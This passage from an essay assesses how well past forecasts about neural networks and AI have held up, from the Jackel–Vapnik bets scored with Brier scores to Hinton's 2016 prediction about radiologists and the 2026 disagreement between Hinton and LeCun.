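| Confidence in own side of the theory bet | Confidence in own side of the usage bet | Jackel's score | Vapnik's score |
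|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Jackel and Vapnik tie in the first three rows because they took opposite sides and each won once. In the last two rows one man is far ahead, but only because of probabilities that nobody recorded. If they had made 20 such bets, each with 70 percent confidence in his own side, and Jackel had won 14, he would have scored 0.21 and Vapnik 0.37, a difference worth discussing.

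Forecasters of very different quality also commonly win one bet out of two. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time will split a pair of independent bets 18 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for someone who is right 70 percent of the time and 50 percent for someone who flips a coin.

Vapnik's side clause is a further problem because it let him bet against Jackel even if he expected a theory. If he thought one was 80 percent likely by 2000, that forecast would get a very poor score of 0.64, even though he won the bet.

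A forecaster who assumed that little would change could have beaten both men. Open theoretical problems usually stay open for another five years, and methods already in products usually still have some users ten years later. Giving 90 percent to each of those outcomes would have scored 0.01. Each man won only the bet in which he sided with the status quo, so it is hard to credit either with unusual foresight.

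Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the lack of such a baseline as one reason we can learn so little from old long-range forecasts. The other reasons are vague wording, missing information about what happened, and confidence that wasn't quantified. The wagers are better than most of the recorded forecasts because they had deadlines, but they share the other faults to some degree.

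### Right on direction, wrong on timing

The popular summary that the believers were right about direction and wrong about timing mixes up different people. LeCun made the clearest forecasts of direction but gave no dates. The dates that DARPA's panels and de Garis missed were for hardware and artificial brains. Jackel accepted dates for neural networks themselves, and he got one right and one wrong.

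Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were not entirely right about direction either, since they were wrong about the need for unsupervised pre-training. Hinton also never claimed that neural networks would outperform other methods on every problem. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he recommends an SVM, or a related method called a Gaussian process, for noisy data with little structure and fewer than about 100 dimensions. He reserves backpropagation for data such as images and speech, whose structure is too complicated for a simple model.

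If anything, the proponents may have had too little confidence in their own method. LeCun told Mitchell that backpropagation turned out to be a better solution than its developers had thought. When colleagues at Facebook built a convolutional network that could pick out one face among millions, he could hardly believe it worked. Well-calibrated forecasters should get about as many bad surprises as good ones, weighted by size. But LeCun was looking back after his approach had succeeded, so he had less reason to dwell on the disappointments.

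Undated forecasts are also easy to get right eventually. Suppose neural networks had a 5 percent chance of a breakthrough in each year after 1995, whatever anyone believed. They would have had a 58 percent chance of succeeding by 2012 and an 87 percent chance by 2035. LeCun's 1998 forecast about learned features would count as a failure if allowed ten years to come true, but as a success if allowed 15.

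Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came closer than most people on either side to getting both direction and timing right. In 1963 he called simulating the brain with nets of artificial neurons an important line of research "with a long-range future", but he did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two unless neurophysiology made a real breakthrough (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project). Neural networks had produced nothing spectacular by 1983. They did later, although neurophysiology had little to do with it. However, Shannon gave no probability, and this is one good forecast picked from a large literature.

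### The timing excuse

Tetlock went back to experts whose forecasts had failed and found that many still held the beliefs behind those forecasts. One common defence was that the event would still happen, only later than they had predicted. Experts whose forecasts had come true seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong.

The excuse that a forecast was wrong only about timing is sometimes fair. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He was right that it would happen but badly wrong about the date, since it took 40 years for a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The result gave less support to his reasons. Early AI researchers hoped that a program able to win at chess would reveal the essence of human thought, but Deep Blue won largely by searching an enormous number of positions.

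The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecast more honestly than most, by naming a new date. According to Muehlhauser, in 1962 Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years. He had moved his date back 16 years in eight, but both forecasts were specific enough to be tested, and both turned out to be wrong.

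The excuse that a forecast was wrong only about timing deserves some credit if the forecaster accepts a new date and the event later happens for roughly the reason he gave. It deserves none if people needed the date to decide what to do. Opponents of neural networks should be able to use the same excuse.

Neither bettor can make much use of the excuse that he was right but early. The theory Jackel predicted still does not exist in the form the bet required, 26 years after the deadline. Vapnik could have used the excuse in 2006, when neural networks were losing users, but they later became dominant. A neural network researcher who said "not yet" in 2000 had no better evidence that he would eventually be proved right than many people whose predictions never came true.

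### Loyal minorities that nobody celebrates

Most people who tell the story of neural networks know that the idea succeeded, and they remember Hinton, Bengio and LeCun for staying loyal to it when it was unfashionable. If ten small groups each hold out for a different unfashionable idea, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of success, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will succeed. The members of a successful group will look like visionaries even if none of the ten groups judged its chances better than the others did.

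Cyc is a well-known example of a long-term research bet that has not succeeded. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, when hand-written expert systems were popular, and led it until his death in 2023. His staff wrote millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge as statements in logic, hoping that a program with enough of them could learn the rest by reading. Cyc found some customers but never became the general reasoner Lenat wanted. Jeff Hawkins, known for the PalmPilot, set out a theory of the brain's cortex in 2004 and founded Numenta to build software based on it. His models have not displaced ordinary neural networks at vision or language. Either approach may still succeed, and its supporters can keep making that claim indefinitely.

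Counting these two groups and the neural network group, one in three succeeded. But all three are on the list because they are famous. If another 20 groups failed and were forgotten, the share would be one in 23, or about 4 percent. Nobody has a list of the forgotten groups, so the share cannot be reliably estimated.

It is unclear who counts as loyal to neural networks. LeCun told Mitchell that when interest in early neural networks collapsed in the late 1960s, many researchers continued the same work under other names. Bernard Widrow at Stanford called his work "adaptive filters", and these became essential to modems. Hinton, the most famous loyalist, gave up on backpropagation in 1981 when it did badly on the first thing he and his colleagues tried, then came back to it in 1985. Fashionable ideas fail as well. LeCun remembers that most pattern recognition papers in the early 1980s were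 about describing images with grammars, an approach he calls, with some qualification, a giant failure.

A low success rate wouldn't make the loyalists foolish. If success is 50 times as valuable as what a researcher gives up to pursue it, a 4 percent chance is worth taking. So their persistence isn't evidence that they gave neural networks better than even odds.

Before 2012, the neural network group regularly produced results that outsiders could check on shared tests, such as the error rates on digits and toys, whereas Cyc had few comparable results. In 2011 LeCun's group submitted a paper on labelling every pixel in a photograph. By his account, the method matched or beat the best accuracy of the time and ran 50 times as fast as its nearest rival. All three reviewers at the leading computer vision conference rejected it, and one objection was that there was no need to learn features that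 people could design by hand. An observer deciding which loyal minority to trust would have done well to look at measurements like these and ignore how long each group had held out.

### What other AI forecasts can add

Larger collections of AI forecasts exist, but hardly any of the forecasts are about neural networks in particular. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, near enough to attract interest but far enough off that the forecaster may have retired by then. They found no support for the theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifetime.

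Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predicted dates looked just like everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) explains the mistake, which both men have accepted. They read one column as a list of experts, but it apparently recorded how each prediction was reached, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber and others appeared as both experts and non-experts.

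Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, 54 percent of predictions by people working specifically on general intelligence fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers. People who expect a technology soon are more likely to choose it as a career. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimistic predictions are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts knows of no other plausible large biases.

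A poll from the early 1970s supports this. While Good was predicting superhuman machines by about 1994, Donald Michie asked researchers in and around the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives 63 of their answers. One chose 10 years, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50 years. The respondents were much less optimistic than the people whose predictions became famous.

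These studies provide no useful base rate for judging Hinton or LeCun. All 15 predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database whose dates had passed by 2012 had failed, but they all concerned the same event, the creation of a human-level machine. Until somebody builds one, every expired prediction of it fails, whether the forecaster was reckless or had sensibly given it a 30 percent chance. Muehlhauser also found that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in a related collection came from three groups, one of them a close circle of futurists, and he warned against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern of dates.

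Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that needs only work and money, which people can forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, which they can't. Mathematicians, for example, rarely say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. The leading proponents thought deep networks needed a new idea, pre-training, but the main needs were faster chips and more photographs. Their problem was therefore more predictable than they realized, and this mistake may be one reason they named no year.

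Levermore (2023) has the only Brier score here based on real probabilities. He took a 2016 survey in which machine learning researchers estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as transcribing speech as well as a human, and checked the median answers in February 2023. He judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones, while the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21.

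| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |

Shuffling the dates reduced accuracy more than shifting them all, which suggests that the researchers knew something about which abilities would come first. This somewhat supports the idea that experts are better at predicting direction than timing, though Levermore shuffled the dates only once. Someone who had guessed in advance that ten of the 32 milestones would come true, and gave each a 31 percent chance, would have scored almost the same as the researchers' 0.21. Levermore's method rounded many of the researchers' probabilities down, so their real score may have been better.

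He also found that the wording of a question can change a forecast. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance of an AI writing a top-forty song within ten years when asked for a date, but 27.5 percent when asked for the probability. If researchers' stated probabilities can shift this much, guesses about what Jackel or Vapnik privately believed in 1995 are worth very little.

### Hinton on radiologists

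In 2016, Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

The ten years have now passed. Programs match specialists at finding some abnormalities in some kinds of scan, but radiologists are in greater demand than ever. American training programmes offered about 1,200 places in 2025, a record. The New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

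That is the excuse Tetlock described, and it is only partly fair here. As a claim about reading images, the forecast has already partly come true and may well do so fully. But his advice to stop training people depended on when it would come true. A doctor who began about five years of specialist training in 2016 qualified in 2021 and has been in demand ever since.

If "obviously" meant 95 percent, the five-year version of the forecast scores 0.90. Hinton would need three more forecasts at the same confidence to come true before his average beat that of someone who always said 50 percent.

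Hinton had been right about which method would classify images best, but he was now predicting what hospitals would do with their staff. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and take responsibility for the result. Hospitals may also order more scans when each one is quicker to read. Armstrong and Sotala warn that eminent people are generally no more accurate than anyone else outside their own field.

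### Hinton and LeCun in 2026

Hinton and LeCun now disagree about what comes next. Hinton warned in 2026 that there is about a year left to act on the risks of AI. LeCun maintains, according to a September 2026 article in Alliancy, that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Anyone who accepts LeCun's view has much less reason to think so little time is left, though both could be right if some other kind of system arrived very quickly.

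LeCun pointed out to Mitchell that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while developers have millions of hours of recorded driving and still cannot train a car that fast. He thinks people learn this quickly because they can imagine the results of their actions, and that a machine would need a similar model of the world, one that predicts what other cars will do and ignores moving leaves. Language models learn by predicting every word, and he thinks that method fails on video because most of the detail is unpredictable. He now runs a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, so he has a stake in being right.

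His later record is mixed, but better than Hinton's radiology forecast. In 2016 he began showing a slide that compared intelligence to a cake. Learning without labels was the bulk of it, learning from labels was the icing, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, was the cherry on top. Language models soon supported his view of learning without labels. He was less right about reinforcement learning, which developers have used heavily to improve the same models at mathematics and programming. He would reply that a computer can easily check millions of attempts in those subjects, much as in a game.

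Hinton was also right in 2020 to call for much larger networks, which turned out to be far more capable.

LeCun compares the present to the years when few researchers wanted neural networks. He told Mitchell that research communities get stuck in one way of thinking, and that it is happening again with language models, which are "sucking the air out of the room". He may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence, because he is again in an unpopular minority and most such minorities never get a success like the one neural networks had on ImageNet.

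The success of 2012 also can't settle whether to believe Hinton or LeCun, because they shared it. A reader who thinks the two are equally likely to be right about the next few years, then learns that both backed neural networks when few others did, has more reason to listen to each of them, but no reason to prefer either. They shared the underlying belief too. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes LeCun telling the Financial Times in January 2026 that "Intelligence really is about learning", and Hinton has spent his career on the same idea.

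Their new forecasts will also be hard to score. LeCun gives no date, and if a system that combines a language model with something else succeeds, he could call it a different path. Hinton gives a date, but nobody can observe the last moment at which action would have worked. To settle their disagreement with a bet, they would need to agree on a task and a deadline and each write down a probability, which Jackel and Vapnik never did.
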